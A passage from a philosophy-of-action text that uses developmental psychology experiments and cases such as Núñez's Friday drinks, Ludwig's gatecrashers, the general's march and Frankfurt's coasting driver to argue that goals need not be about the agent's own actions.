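If goals can leave out the agent's own actions, it should be possible to find people whose goals do. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) looked for such goals in two-year-olds in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. Toddlers readily pick up things adults drop. They might want to be the one who helps, perhaps to get credit, or they might just want the adult to have the thing back. Both wishes lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell which they have by watching them help. The researchers therefore compared children who helped with children who saw somebody else help.

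Thirty-six children took part, twelve in each of three groups. Each child looked through what seemed to be the window of a small house and saw a man on a screen stacking cans or drawing. He dropped the last can, or his crayon, and reached for it unhappily. An eye tracker then measured the child's pupils while the screen showed coloured bubbles. A parent then carried the child into the house, where the man himself was reaching for the object. In the first group the parent let go, and ten of the twelve children gave him the object, usually within about six seconds. In the second group the parent held the child back and nobody helped. In the third group the parent held the child back while a second adult picked up the object. Afterwards, the children watched the bubbles through the window again while the tracker took a second measurement of their pupils.

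Pupils widen when a person is aroused. When nobody had helped the man, the children's pupils were on average 11 per cent wider than before. The average increase was 4 per cent both among the children who could help him and among those who saw another adult do it. Both groups differed significantly from the no-help group (p = .02 and p = .006, respectively) but not from each other (p = .83). Hepach and colleagues concluded that the children wanted the man to be helped and did not need to do it themselves. In terms of the party example, the children's own helping was at most a means to getting him helped.

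The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The experiment included so few children that the published averages and spreads are compatible with a real difference of about five percentage points between helping and watching, not much less than the seven-point gap it detected. Pupils also widen for many reasons. The researchers themselves note that pupil size shows how aroused someone is, not whether the feeling is pleasant. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, add that it can reflect attention, surprise or the effort of remembering something unfinished. They list three other motives that would fit the results. The children might have wanted to put things back in order, to see the man's task completed, or to join in with what an adult was doing.

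These alternatives do not all matter equally for the range of goals. A child who wants the crayon back on the table, or the drawing finished, may not care about the man, but her goal is still something that someone else could bring about. Only the wish to join in would make her own participation part of her goal. Pletti and colleagues favour this last explanation, and they find support for it in a later experiment in which objects lay scattered on the floor and the adult needed only half of them. Children with wider pupils were quicker to pick something up, but what they picked up was no more likely to be something the adult needed. However, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) reports that children's arousal rose when they saw one adult respond to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison without a person in need.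 This counts against a mere liking for order.

Pletti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that each experiment in this series had used new procedures, so nobody had directly replicated any of the results. The closest thing to a replication since then uses a different measure. Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping*, used a depth camera to record how upright children stood after an adult had received help, since people tend to stand taller when they are pleased. The 31 two-year-olds seemed equally pleased whether they or another adult had helped. The 33 five-year-olds stood taller when they had helped, and in a second study five-year-olds showed more of this pleasure when someone was watching. It is encouraging that the posture results agree with the pupil results, although Hepach led both studies. However, a later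 cross-cultural study found no systematic change in children's pupils when a problem arose or when it was resolved. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children’s helping affected by helpees’ need?*, found that children of three and a half preferred to help a person in need over one who was not, but children of one and a half did not, so the youngest helpers may not be responding to need at all.

Even toddlers seem to care who helps in some situations. In *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) let 128 two- and three-year-olds play with a toy train that carried coloured water. Half of the children had a turn that led to a spill over an adult's part of the game, while the rest saw another adult cause the spill. Then either the child or someone else helped to repair the damage. Children who had only seen the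 accident calmed down no matter who helped, but those who thought they had caused it calmed down if they could help and stayed aroused if someone else helped instead. In *Toddlers' intrinsic motivation to return help to their benefactor*, Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2019) found that toddlers whom an adult had helped stayed more aroused when they could not return the help themselves.

Pletti and colleagues take the spilled-water result as evidence of a self-centred motive, perhaps frustration at failing a second task. The researchers who ran the study suggest guilt and a wish to make up. On either reading, the child's own action has become part of what she wants, as it is for an adult who wants to keep her promise. The children were not choosing between goals in the abstract, and arousal is not the same as having a goal. But if the results hold up, the same child can sometimes want a thing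 done and sometimes want to do it herself, which is hard to explain if every goal is about one's own actions.

### Friday drinks

Another argument for wide-ranging intentions starts from what intentions do. The philosopher Carlos Núñez says he intends that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday. He can invite them and try to persuade them, but they may have better things to do, so he does not think the get-together is under his control. He believes most philosophers of action would deny that he can really intend this.

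Núñez assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. A clock counts as a clock because it keeps time, whether it has springs or a quartz crystal inside. Likewise, a state of mind that does everything intentions do is an intention. Drawing mainly on Bratman and Alfred Mele, Núñez holds that intentions motivate and control behaviour, end deliberation about whether to pursue something, guide the pursuit, and shape later planning. He argues that a person who has three dispositions together is in a state that does all this, and that he has all three towards Friday's drinks.

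*Stability* is the disposition to treat pursuit of the end as settled and to monitor progress towards it. Núñez does not reconsider every morning whether to pursue his goal for Friday. If two friends have not replied by Wednesday, he notices and changes what he does.

*Consistency* is the disposition to rule out further ends that would prevent this one. One of the friends owes Núñez money, and Núñez believes the friend would stay away if reminded of the debt. So he does not adopt the goal of reminding him this week. If he merely hoped for drinks on Friday, he might ask for the money anyway and accept the risk.

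*Means-end coherence* is an agent's disposition to work out what his end requires, intend to do it, and do it if he can. If the drinks won't happen unless he sends some emails or makes some calls, he does so.

It is hard to deny that someone could have these dispositions towards an evening with friends. The dispositions are his alone, because nobody can be disposed on another person's behalf, even though the evening also involves his friends. So if these dispositions are enough for an intention, he intends that he and his friends all meet. A critic therefore has to find something else that intentions do and Núñez's state does not.

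One candidate is that people plan on the assumption that they will do what they intend. Someone who intends to spend Friday in Paris books a hotel there and does not also make plans for Friday at home. Núñez cannot just assume that his friends will come. He replies that people do not always make this assumption even about their own actions. Suppose you intend to walk to work before it rains, and are 99 per cent sure that you will manage it. If getting wet would be terrible, you still take an umbrella, which you would leave at home if you were assuming that you would succeed. The example shows that you can intend something and still prepare for failure, as Núñez might by choosing a pub where he would not mind drinking alone. The assumption is still important, since much planning would be impossible without it.

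Núñez borrows his list of what intentions do from other philosophers and does not defend it, so a critic may want to add to it. If Velleman is right that an intention must settle the matter it concerns, Núñez's attitude towards the drinks is not an intention. Núñez is willing to give up the word to such critics and call his attitude a "practical commitment" instead. It would still differ from a desire in the ways that made philosophers interested in intentions, because it ends deliberation, excludes conflicting ends and leads him to take the necessary steps. The choice of word matters even less to the question of what can be a goal. The academic who applied for two incompatible posts had each post as a goal without being disposed to make her goals consistent. Núñez does have that disposition, so his Friday evening more than meets the requirements for being a goal, even though it depends mostly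 on other people turning up.

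## Is a goal about something else only an intention to bring it about?

A defender of the own-action condition can accept that Núñez has all these dispositions towards Friday's drinks. She can even let him say that he intends his friends to be there, if she can add that he is speaking loosely. She thinks he really intends to do something that will get them there, such as sending the emails. If she is right, an intention that seems to be about other people or things is actually about the agent's own conduct.

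### The piggy-back thesis

Vermazen (1993), in *Objects of intention*, called this claim the piggy-back thesis. His example is a dinner host who intends that two guests, Bud and Pearl, sit together. According to the thesis, "I intend that Bud and Pearl sit together" is short for "I intend to do something to bring it about that they sit together". Intentions that seem to be about anything other than the agent's acts "must always ride piggy-back on intentions to act".

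This is the best fallback for defenders of the own-action condition, because it concedes so little. They can accept that the host uses English correctly when he describes his plans for the table. They can also agree with Ferrero that the seating guides what the host does, since it is part of the description of what he intends to do. And they can explain why a host who would do nothing about the seating seems only to want the pair to sit together.

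Counterexamples are also hard to find. A critic needs an example of somebody who intends that something be the case but does not intend to do anything to bring it about, and the defender can nearly always point to a matching intention to act.

Kirk Ludwig has given the fullest argument for the thesis. In *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), he explains what groups do and intend in terms of the individuals in them, so he needs an account of how one person can intend something that several people will do. On his account, each of them intends to bring it about. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, he accordingly holds that nothing in shared agency threatens any plausible own-action condition.

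### Gatecrashers

Ludwig's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an attitude is the kind of thing that can be satisfied or unsatisfied, the conditions in which it is satisfied give its content. Ludwig calls this the satisfaction principle, and John Searle is its best-known advocate. A belief is satisfied when it is true, so the belief that it is raining has the content *that it is raining*.
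2. An intention is satisfied only if the agent carries it out.
3. To carry out an intention, the agent must do something as a result of it, and must see what she does as connected with her end.
4. Therefore the content of every intention includes the agent's doing something towards her end.

To support the premises about carrying out intentions, Ludwig imagines a host who intends that Bud and Pearl sit together at his party but forgets to invite them. They hear about the party from someone else, gatecrash, and happen to sit together. The host's desire is satisfied, but he has not carried out his intention because he did nothing in pursuit of it.

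Like the case of the hospital dentist, the example shows that an intention needs more than for its end to come about, which everyone in this dispute accepts. They disagree about whether the extra requirement is part of what the host intends or a condition for an intention to work. Only the satisfaction principle makes it part of what he intends.

Ferrero thinks the principle looks plausible only because "satisfied" means "correct" for beliefs and "fulfilled" for desires. Both conditions happen to match the attitude's content, but that gives us no reason to expect a match for intentions.

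Ludwig's own descriptions of intentions do not obviously follow the principle either. In *Reply to Ferrero*, he gives the content of an intention to order apple pie as *to order apple pie*, yet he holds that the intention is satisfied only if the diner orders the pie as a result of executing that intention. The short version may be an abbreviation. But if it is a fair statement of what the diner intends, then *that Bud and Pearl sit together* looks like a fair statement of what the host intends.

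Núñez points out that Ludwig's host forgot his guests completely, so the host's intention had no influence on him. Núñez suggests a different host, who believes that Bud and Pearl will sit together as long as he doesn't invite Sally, and who therefore never forms the intention to invite her. This host's intention that Bud and Pearl sit together has controlled his conduct, although he has taken no step towards seating anyone. The lack of such control is enough to explain why Ludwig's host did not succeed.

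Ludwig could count leaving Sally out as doing something. But if "doing something" includes ruling out a guest, or just keeping an eye on the table, the satisfaction principle implausibly implies that the host's goal includes his own vigilance, when he may be thinking only about Bud and Pearl.

Núñez presented some of these criticisms in a conference talk, *I intend that we J* (2020), where "J" stands for any joint action. Ludwig replied that he and Searle meant satisfaction conditions to be very fine-grained. Two conditions can differ even if neither could hold without the other, as a figure's having three straight sides differs from its having three angles. This may answer the complaint that the principle treats different contents as the same. But Ludwig adds that an attitude's content determines its satisfaction conditions. If so, we have to know what the host intends before we can state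 the conditions finely enough, so we can't use them to find out what he intends.

### The general's afternoon

Núñez's main counterexample to the piggy-back thesis is a general who intends his troops to march south tomorrow. Núñez picks a general because many philosophers already accept that people can intend the actions of those under their authority. The general gives the order in the morning, certain that the troops will obey. By the afternoon he believes he need do nothing more to make them march, so he no longer intends to do anything that would bring the march about. If the piggy-back thesis were true, he would have stopped intending them to march as soon as he gave the order.

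That seems absurd. Suppose the general sent the order in cipher, and a lieutenant who had trouble reading it asks him that afternoon whether he intends the troops to march south. The general will say that he does.

What the general can rationally plan is better evidence for Núñez than what the general says, which a defender might again dismiss as loose speech. Suppose the general believes that cutting the troops' provisions would prevent the march. It would then be irrational for him to intend that afternoon to cut them. If he merely hoped that the troops would march, he could cut them anyway, just as Núñez could ask his friend for the money if he merely hoped for Friday's drinks. The general can change his mind about the march if saving the provisions matters more, but he can't sensibly plan both. So even after he has finished acting, his attitude that afternoon is still subject to the rational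 demands that distinguish intentions from hopes.

The general will still keep the march in mind, avoid plans that conflict with it, and give another order if he learns that the first went astray. These might be the acts he intends, but Núñez doubts it, because people are disposed to do many things that they don't intend to do. Unlike the pianist who resolves to stick to her resolutions, the general has no doubts about himself, and he is thinking about his troops. Besides, if he intended to monitor the march, he would also be disposed to monitor whether he was monitoring it, which is hard to believe.

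Núñez also argues that such intentions would not help the defender. Suppose the general sets out to turn himself into what Vermazen called an "input–output device", which would respond to news of the troops exactly as someone who intended the march would. If he succeeds, he has all the dispositions that, according to Núñez, make up an intention that the troops march, and so he has the intention that the defender says is impossible. Someone who rejects Núñez's functionalism can resist this, but she must explain what the general still lacks.

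### The cup under the tap

Ludwig has a simpler proposal about what the general intends in the afternoon. He made it about an example from Núñez's 2020 talk, in which a man intends that he and his wife sell their car and has already done everything he needed to do. Ludwig compares him with someone who puts a cup under a tap, turns on the water and waits. It would be odd to say that she no longer intends to fill the cup, but Ludwig thinks her state has changed. She has carried out her intention to do something that would get the cup filled. Since the cup isn't full yet, she is prepared to step in, so she now has a *conditional* intention to intervene if necessary. The man with the car has one too. By the same reasoning, the general intends to give another order if the first one fails.

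Ludwig also considers a couple in which the wife sells the car while her husband is away. He suggests that both spouses count as sellers only because the husband agreed to the sale and so made his wife their agent. If the government had seized the car and sold it to pay their taxes, both would have lost it, but it would not follow that they had sold it. The husband's part was to agree to the sale, and afterwards he too needs only a conditional intention to intervene.

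This is a good reply to Núñez. It explains our reluctance to say that the general has stopped intending anything, without giving him an intention about what other people do. It even covers the case of the provisions. If the general cut them, he would create exactly the kind of trouble he intends to put right, so he would be planning to cut the provisions while committed to restoring them.

But the reply changes the thesis by adding a condition. "I intend that they march" now has to mean something like "I intend to do something to bring it about that they march, if anything still needs doing".

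The reply also fits badly with Ludwig's argument for the thesis, which assumed that an intention is satisfied only if the agent carries it out by doing something. In his reply to Ferrero, Ludwig says that a conditional intention is satisfied if its condition is not met. If the troops march without more help, the general's conditional intention is satisfied even though he does nothing. Ludwig could limit the assumption to unconditional intentions, but then his argument would not cover the general's intention in the afternoon.

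Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, gives a different account of what happens when the condition is never met. In his example from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. If Don Giovanni can no longer try, Masetto's intention has become moot rather than been carried out, because the circumstances it was meant for can't arise. This seems right about Masetto, but it would be strange to say the same about the general. When his troops reach the south, he will think he has got exactly what he intended all along, not that his intention of the previous afternoon has lapsed. Ludwig can answer that the general is thinking of the intention he executed in the morning, which reached its end a day later. That is a fair answer, but it means the march was still an unachieved end of the general's throughout the afternoon.

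Ludwig's definition of a conditional intention causes a more serious difficulty. *What are Conditional Intentions?* (Ludwig 2015) describes such an intention as a commitment to a contingency plan. The agent must not yet know whether the contingency will arise, and she must be able to find out without undue burden. The woman at the tap fits this description, since the water might stop and she would see it stop. Now suppose the general is certain that his troops will obey and that nothing will get in their way. He is then certain that he won't have to intervene, so by Ludwig's definition he has no conditional intention to intervene.

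The general's behaviour supports this conclusion. Ludwig says that someone with a conditional intention has to investigate whether the condition obtains, or at least stay alert to it. A general who is certain that the troops will march can rationally go to bed early and let his staff do the same. But it would be irrational for him to plan to cut the provisions at dawn. He still intends that the troops march, although he no longer has a contingency plan. The piggy-back thesis is about all intentions, so this general is a problem for it, even though few real generals are so certain. Ludwig's account may well be right about generals who are less certain and sit up waiting for news.

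### One intention or several?

Ludwig's proposal also divides the general's day into several intentions. In the morning he intends to act, and in the afternoon he has a conditional intention. If a rider reports at dusk that a bridge has collapsed, he forms a new unconditional intention to have it repaired. Ludwig separates these intentions because they commit people to different conduct. A politician who intends to run for office only if the incumbent does not will try to find out the incumbent's plans. Once she intends to run outright, she registers, raises money and campaigns.

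Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, thinks that an intention like the politician's survives such changes. When she learns that the incumbent is retiring, his retirement becomes a background condition that she can stop investigating. If he then seems to be reconsidering, she has to start watching him again, but she does not need a new intention. This suggests that the general, too, has had one intention since the morning, that his troops march south. He has to do little to carry it out in the afternoon, but a good deal when the rider arrives.

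Ludwig replies that what the person would want overall in each situation she thinks possible stays the same through the changes. The general would then have a series of intentions based on constant preferences. This is coherent, but different conduct is weak evidence of different intentions. A pianist can buy the score one week and practise the slow movement the next with a single intention to learn the sonata.

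Ferrero's account also has a weakness, because it says that the conditions an intention depends on remain part of its content. Ludwig objects with the case of a shopper who finds strawberry gelato on his list but has forgotten that he wanted it for friends who are coming to dinner. He puts it in his basket anyway. He still knows what he intends and has forgotten only his reason. If the reason were part of the content, he would have forgotten what he intended. Gillessen, in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, also sees no good motive for adding hidden conditions. Someone who intends to go to the theatre would not go if an earthquake were about to destroy the city, but that is no reason to include a condition about earthquakes in her intention.

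Ludwig seems right about the gelato. But his point also weakens the piggy-back thesis, because it shows that an intention can depend on something that is not part of its content. The general's intention may likewise depend on his being ready to act, without being about his own acts.

### Readiness and regress

Núñez has a general argument against explaining readiness by a further intention. Being ready to take whatever steps prove necessary is part of what it is to intend something. Suppose a person could be ready in this way only by intending to be. The man selling his car would then need a second intention, to take further steps if the sale ran into trouble. But this intention would involve its own readiness, perhaps to check his messages for signs of trouble, which would require a third intention, and so on. He therefore could not intend to sell the car without infinitely many other intentions.

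Andrew, a commentator on the talk, was not convinced. He pointed out that being ready to take steps when they are needed is much like having a policy, and that Bratman counts policies as intentions. A shopkeeper with a policy of refunding anyone who has a receipt is committed to acting in circumstances she anticipates. She doesn't need a further intention to watch for receipts, because her policy can be to give a refund when someone produces one. So the man could have a policy of helping the sale along without starting a regress.

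Andrew is right that one such policy does not start a regress. A regress would require the much stronger assumption that *all* readiness comes from an intention to be ready, which Ludwig does not have to make. He can say that the general has a conditional intention to intervene, and that being ready to intervene is just part of having that intention.

Núñez replied that a person can have a policy of taking the necessary steps, but can also be ready to take them without one. This weaker claim is enough for his argument. If the general's readiness to keep a conditional intention can be part of having that intention, then his readiness to help the march can be part of intending the march. The regress argument does not prove that it is, but it shows that at some point a person must be ready without a further intention. A defender of the own-action condition therefore needs an independent reason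 for saying that this can happen only with intentions to act.

Someone can also be ready to act without having a policy. If the lieutenant had asked in the afternoon what to do about a collapsed bridge, the general might have said that he had never thought about it. Yet when the rider comes, he sends for the engineers at once. He had no plan for bridges, but he could work out what to do from his settled aim that his troops march south. The defender can credit him with a broader policy of doing whatever the march requires, but he can't work out what to do from that policy until he compares the state of the road with what the march requires.

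For this reason the dispute matters less for goals than for intentions. Ludwig himself says that the woman at the tap is prepared to step in because her goal, a full cup, has not been met. She watches the water level to decide whether to intervene, and she will turn off the tap when the water reaches the top. Even if she *intends* only her own actions, she directs them towards a state of the cup.

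## Can a goal be reached by not acting?

The woman at the tap had to turn on the water before she could stand back and wait. Some goals seem to need even less. If she wants a warm room and comes home to a stove that is already burning well, she may only have to leave it alone. But if people can pursue a goal by leaving things alone, we need to distinguish them from people who do nothing and only hope the goal will be reached.

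### Not smoking, not watering and not steering

An omission can itself be a goal, as not smoking is for a man who has given up cigarettes. Reaching that goal may take plenty of action, such as chewing gum, avoiding certain friends and walking home by a route without a tobacconist. In *Causalism and Intentional Omission*, Shepherd repeats Randolph Clarke's example of Charles, a smoker who doubts that he can last a week without cigarettes. Perhaps nobody can intend what he expects to fail at, so Charles may only intend to *try* not to smoke. But if he gets through the week, he has still intentionally gone without cigarettes, which was his goal.

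A goal like this is about the agent's own conduct, so a defender of the own-action condition can accept it if she stretches "action" to include what a person deliberately leaves undone. However, Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, doubts that an intention not to do something can be analysed as an intention to act.

An omission can also be a means to something else. Suppose a gardener's goal is for a weed in one of her greenhouse pots to die, so she waters the other pots and leaves that one dry. She would be just as pleased if a frost killed the weed overnight. If the roof leaks and the weed revives, not watering it is no longer enough, and she has to move the pot or dig the weed out.

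Unlike the gardener, the woman with the stove is not withholding anything. Events are already going as she wants, and she only has to watch them. If the fire sinks, she will put on another log.

### The coasting driver

The best-known example of someone who gets what he wants by watching comes from a 1978 paper by Harry Frankfurt. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is entirely satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls, but he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and can do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt held that the car is therefore moving under the driver's guidance.

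It matters that the driver himself would make the adjustments. Carter notes, in setting out Frankfurt's view, that a person's pupils also adjust when the light fades, but the person does not guide them. It also matters that the driver could make the adjustments. A child strapped into the back seat may sit just as still and want just as much to reach the bottom of the hill, but unlike the driver, she could not turn the wheel if the car began to drift.

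Ferrero cites the driver for comparison in discussing agents who reach a goal just by monitoring a favourable course of events. He calls an intervention "antagonistic" if it changes how events would otherwise go. He thinks an agent who never has to make such an intervention can still achieve her goal, as long as she is able and ready to make corrections, and that the achievement is "still the agent's doing".

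Núñez agrees with nearly all of this. If the driver intends the car to reach a certain spot and it gets there, Núñez says, his intention is satisfied. But Núñez hesitates to call this the driver's doing. Strictly speaking, the driver does nothing that he thinks of as causing the car to arrive. He does something only in the very broad sense that he keeps track of the car, stays ready to steer, and does not take up conflicting goals.

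This disagreement is mostly about the word "doing", and neither answer supports the own-action condition. If Núñez is right to hesitate, the driver has reached a goal that was not an action of his. If arriving was the driver's doing, his doing it was his target only in the formal sense that Ferrero allows for every pursuit.

It is harder to explain how the driver's pursuit contributed to his arrival, as executive success requires, because gravity alone moved the car. One answer is that he could have turned off into a lay-by but didn't, because he wanted to reach the bottom. His intention therefore seems to explain why he left the wheel alone. Philosophers disagree about how an intention can explain something not happening.

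### What makes an omission intentional?

It is not obvious how to extend causal theories of action to omissions. On these theories, an intentional action must be caused at least partly by a relevant intention. But if an omission is just the absence of an action, there may be nothing for the intention to cause.

Carolina Sartorio argued in 2009 that the cause is different. In her example, which Shepherd quotes, someone sees a child drowning in a pond, thinks about jumping in, decides not to and eats an ice cream instead. The child died because she did not jump in, not because she ate an ice cream. Sartorio thinks we should explain the omission in the same way. The person stayed on the bank because she did not form an intention to jump in. She also formed an intention *not* to jump in, but that seems irrelevant, since she would have stayed there anyway without an intention to jump.

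The difficulty is that when people fail to form an intention to do something, they often have not intentionally omitted to do it. Shepherd says that when he watches basketball he often wonders whether to get a beer, and sometimes gets distracted before he decides. He has not formed an intention to get one, but he has not intentionally gone without one either. Sartorio therefore says that the person by the pond *intentionally* did not form the intention to jump in, having weighed the reasons for and against. Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, objects that someone can weigh the reasons and still fail to make up her mind. He also thinks it is a mistake to explain why one omission is intentional by appealing to another, because we would then have to explain why that one is intentional.

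Clarke holds that an agent intentionally omits to act only if her intention not to act causes some of what she then thinks and does. He imagines that Diana decides not to save a drowning child, wonders what to do instead, and walks over to get a better view. In a second version, neuroscientists have put a chip in her brain and happen to switch it on just after she decides. The chip, rather than her decision, causes her to wonder what to do and to walk over. Clarke judges that in this version Diana does not intentionally omit to jump in, because her decision has no influence on anything that follows.

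The chip also has a flaw that makes the case awkward for Sartorio. It would not have worked if Diana had just decided to jump into water, so her not intending to jump did make a difference to whether she jumped. If the absence of an intention can ever cause an omission, it seems to have caused this one, yet the omission does not seem intentional.

Shepherd agrees with Clarke that the intention has to cause something, but thinks Clarke picks the wrong effect. In one example, Kevin usually wakes his wife from her nap at two o'clock. Today he decides not to, goes for a jog, and comes back at half past two to find her awake and angry. She correctly accuses him of deliberately not waking her. Kevin's decision may have led him to think about jogging, but it could just as well have led him to think about beer, and neither thought has much to do with letting his wife sleep. For Shepherd, the relevant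 effect is that the decision disposed Kevin not to wake her. It changed his beliefs and motives so that they would have tended to keep him from waking her if the question had come up again.

Neither Clarke nor Shepherd requires the intention to cause the omission itself, and Clarke doubts that absences can cause anything. Bacchini (2018) defends the causal theory differently, arguing in *Reconciling omissions and causalism* that people omit to do one thing by doing another, as someone might omit to go to New York by going to Seattle. On his view, the omission and the action done instead do not compete as causes, so Sartorio has not shown that the intention plays no causal role. One of Clarke's examples seems to count against this. Tom goes home to bed while his friends drink until dawn. He intentionally omits to toast the sunrise with them, although at dawn he is asleep and not performing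 any action. Bacchini can reply that being asleep can take the place of the action when a person is not acting at all.

Most of this dispute does not affect what can be a goal. The gardener can aim at the weed's death whether her not watering it is a mere absence or something that occurs by way of her watering the other pots. She is counting on her omission to kill the weed, but she does not need to know whether absences can be causes. She only needs to know that the weed will live if she waters it and die if she does not. Clarke's *Omissions* explains the results of omissions in roughly this way. In his example, his wife's disappointment results from his not getting the milk, in the sense that she would not have been disappointed if he had concentrated on what he needed to do.

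Shepherd's account of dispositions is more relevant to goals. A man whose goal is not to smoke may go all day without thinking about cigarettes. What he would do if a friend offered him one shows that he has the goal. Shepherd also requires an intentional omission to match what the agent intends. Jim decides not to buy milk, hoping to annoy his spouse, but she is delighted, perhaps because she has already bought some. Jim does not please her intentionally. His omission could have many results, but his only goal is to annoy her.

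### The unwatered plants

An agent can also know what her omission will lead to without aiming at it. Jack has promised to water your plants, but goes skiing instead. He foresees that he will not be there to water them, but he does not intend to leave them dry. Shepherd leaves open whether Jack's omission is intentional. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about side effects that someone knowingly brings about by acting, without trying to.

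Jack does not have dry plants as a goal, however that disagreement is settled. If a neighbour offered to water them while he was away, Jack would be relieved, or at worst indifferent. If the neighbour watered the gardener's weed, the gardener would ask him to stop. Both Jack and the gardener leave their plants unwatered, knowing what will happen, but only the gardener would act to keep hers dry.

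So even if Jack's omission is intentional, because he knew about it and chose to go skiing anyway, it does not follow that the omission or its results were goals of his. Readiness to intervene distinguishes him from the gardener better than the word "intentional" does.

### Testing the driver's readiness

If readiness to intervene also distinguishes pursuing a goal by waiting from merely hoping, then changing the driver's readiness should change whether he has the goal. In each of the following cases, the driver never steers, the car coasts to the bottom of the hill, and he is glad to arrive.

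| The driver | Would he try to steer if the car drifted? | Could he steer it? | Is he pursuing his arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His steering has jammed, but he does not know it | Yes | No | Yes |
| His steering has jammed, and he knows it | No | No | Not unless he can try something else |
| He would not bother to steer | No | Yes | No |

The driver who does not know that his steering has jammed watches the road just as Frankfurt's driver does, and for the same reason. If a gust pushed the car towards the verge, he would try to steer back and only then discover the jam. He is prepared to intervene, but he could not do so effectively. This suggests that whether he has the goal depends on what he is prepared to do, given what he believes, and not on whether his intervention would work.

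The arrival of the driver with the jammed steering is less clearly an achievement. Ferrero requires an agent who succeeds by watching to be *able* to make corrections as well as ready to, and this seems right. Frankfurt's driver could have turned off the road, so his arrival depended on him. The driver with the jammed steering would have ended up in the same place even if he had tried to turn off.

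Frankfurt gives a reason to doubt this verdict. In a 1969 paper he imagined that Jones decides on his own to do something, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Black never has to interfere. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have avoided it, because Black's presence played no part in what happened. The jammed steering played no part in the driver's arrival either, so perhaps we should ignore it too. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two papers are incompatible, and that if acting consists in guiding what happens, the example of Jones and Black fails.

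Someone who accepts Frankfurt's conclusion about Jones can still treat the driver differently. Jones's action produced the result, whereas the driver did nothing to move the car. The driver could contribute to its arrival only by having control over it, and he had none.

Shepherd describes a similar case, in which a child intends not to move and alien rays then paralyse her. He thinks she may no longer be performing the action of holding still, but may continue to omit intentionally to move. He also finds it plausible that a person can't intentionally omit to do what she is unable to do, such as jump over the moon. The two claims are hard to accept together unless the paralysed child still has a general ability to move, as a pianist with her hands tied still has the ability to play. Either way, being still is the child's goal both before and after the rays strike.

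The driver who knows that his steering has jammed may still be able to brake or keep working at the lock. As long as he thinks that one of these might help him reach the bottom, he can still pursue that goal. If he believes that nothing he does will make any difference, he has nothing to be ready to do and can only hope. His desire and the car's course may be the same as they were a minute earlier, when he thought the steering worked, and only his belief about what he can do has changed.

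The driver who would not bother to steer wants to reach the bottom, but if the car rolled into a lay-by, he would settle for stopping there. His desire is satisfied when he arrives, but he was not pursuing anything. In an intermediate case, a driver might nudge the wheel to keep the car on course but not get out and push if it stopped. This second driver does have the goal of reaching the bottom, though he will not go to much trouble for it.

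The test gives sensible results in these cases, but readiness to intervene is not enough for having a goal. Nearly everyone would shout if a stranger were about to step in front of a bus, yet few people spend their day pursuing strangers' safety. The driver differs from them because he already has a destination in mind and keeps checking where the car is going. He would have to keep checking even if, as Ludwig would say, he had only a conditional intention to steer. Someone with a settled goal can stop watching for a while, as the general does when he goes to bed, provided he would act if someone woke him with bad news.

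A person can also pursue a goal without being ready to intervene. An archer who has shot her last arrow can do nothing more to make it hit the target, but she was certainly trying to hit it. Or suppose a driver has bet that his car will coast to the bottom of a hill without any steering. He picks his starting point carefully, points the wheels straight and lets off the brake. He won't touch the wheel even if the car drifts, because steering would lose him the bet. He too has pursued his goal, by setting the car up properly beforehand. Readiness to intervene is therefore a test only for people who claim to be pursuing a goal *by* waiting.

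### The sharks

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described a bystander in a position like that of the driver with the jammed steering. He sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save her, and decides not to try. Unknown to him, sharks between him and the child would have stopped him from reaching her. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, although he may be responsible for not trying.

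A general principle in the dissertation *Omissions and Other Acts* (1985) supports this verdict. It holds that a person can be responsible for an action she could not have refrained from, but can be responsible for omitting an action only if she was able to perform it. In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke (2011) argues that Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility for omissions gives mistaken verdicts in many cases, and he sketches an alternative.

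Whoever is right about responsibility, the child's death was not the bystander's goal, just as the dry plants were not Jack's. The bystander wanted to save himself some effort, and he would not have stopped a lifeguard from helping.

Suppose the bystander will inherit the child's money and stays on the beach because he wants her to die. Her death is his goal, and not swimming out is his means to it. But because of the sharks, she would have died even if he had swum out, so staying on the beach made no difference. He may still have contributed in another way if he was also keeping watch and could either have called a lifeguard or sent one to the wrong end of the beach. He would then have had the kind of control over her death that Frankfurt's driver has over the car.

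## Can another person's free action be one's goal?

An heir who sends a lifeguard to the wrong end of the beach relies on the lifeguard to believe him and run there. Many goals depend on other people in this way, and some goals are themselves other people's actions. The lifeguard's run is free in the ordinary sense that he decides to run and could have decided not to. If running is up to him, we may wonder how it could be anyone else's goal.

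### From orders to predictions

Authority is the easiest case, since Velleman and many others accept that a commanding officer can intend what his obedient subordinates will do.

But the soldiers still decide to obey. A general whose army is about to mutiny has the right to order a march but can't settle whether it happens. A man can count on a lift from a brother who has never refused him one, even though he has no right to command it. So the officer can settle what his subordinates do because they respond reliably, regardless of what he is entitled to demand. If so, authority differs only in degree from other ways of getting people to do things.

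A mother who asks her son to tidy his bedroom gives him a reason, which he can reject. If she persuades him, she may point out reasons he already had, such as a friend who will need space on the floor. She may also say nothing to him and invite his grandmother for Sunday, because she knows he always tidies before his grandmother visits. She is then relying on a prediction, but he still makes up his own mind. In all these cases, his tidying is her goal because it guides what she does.

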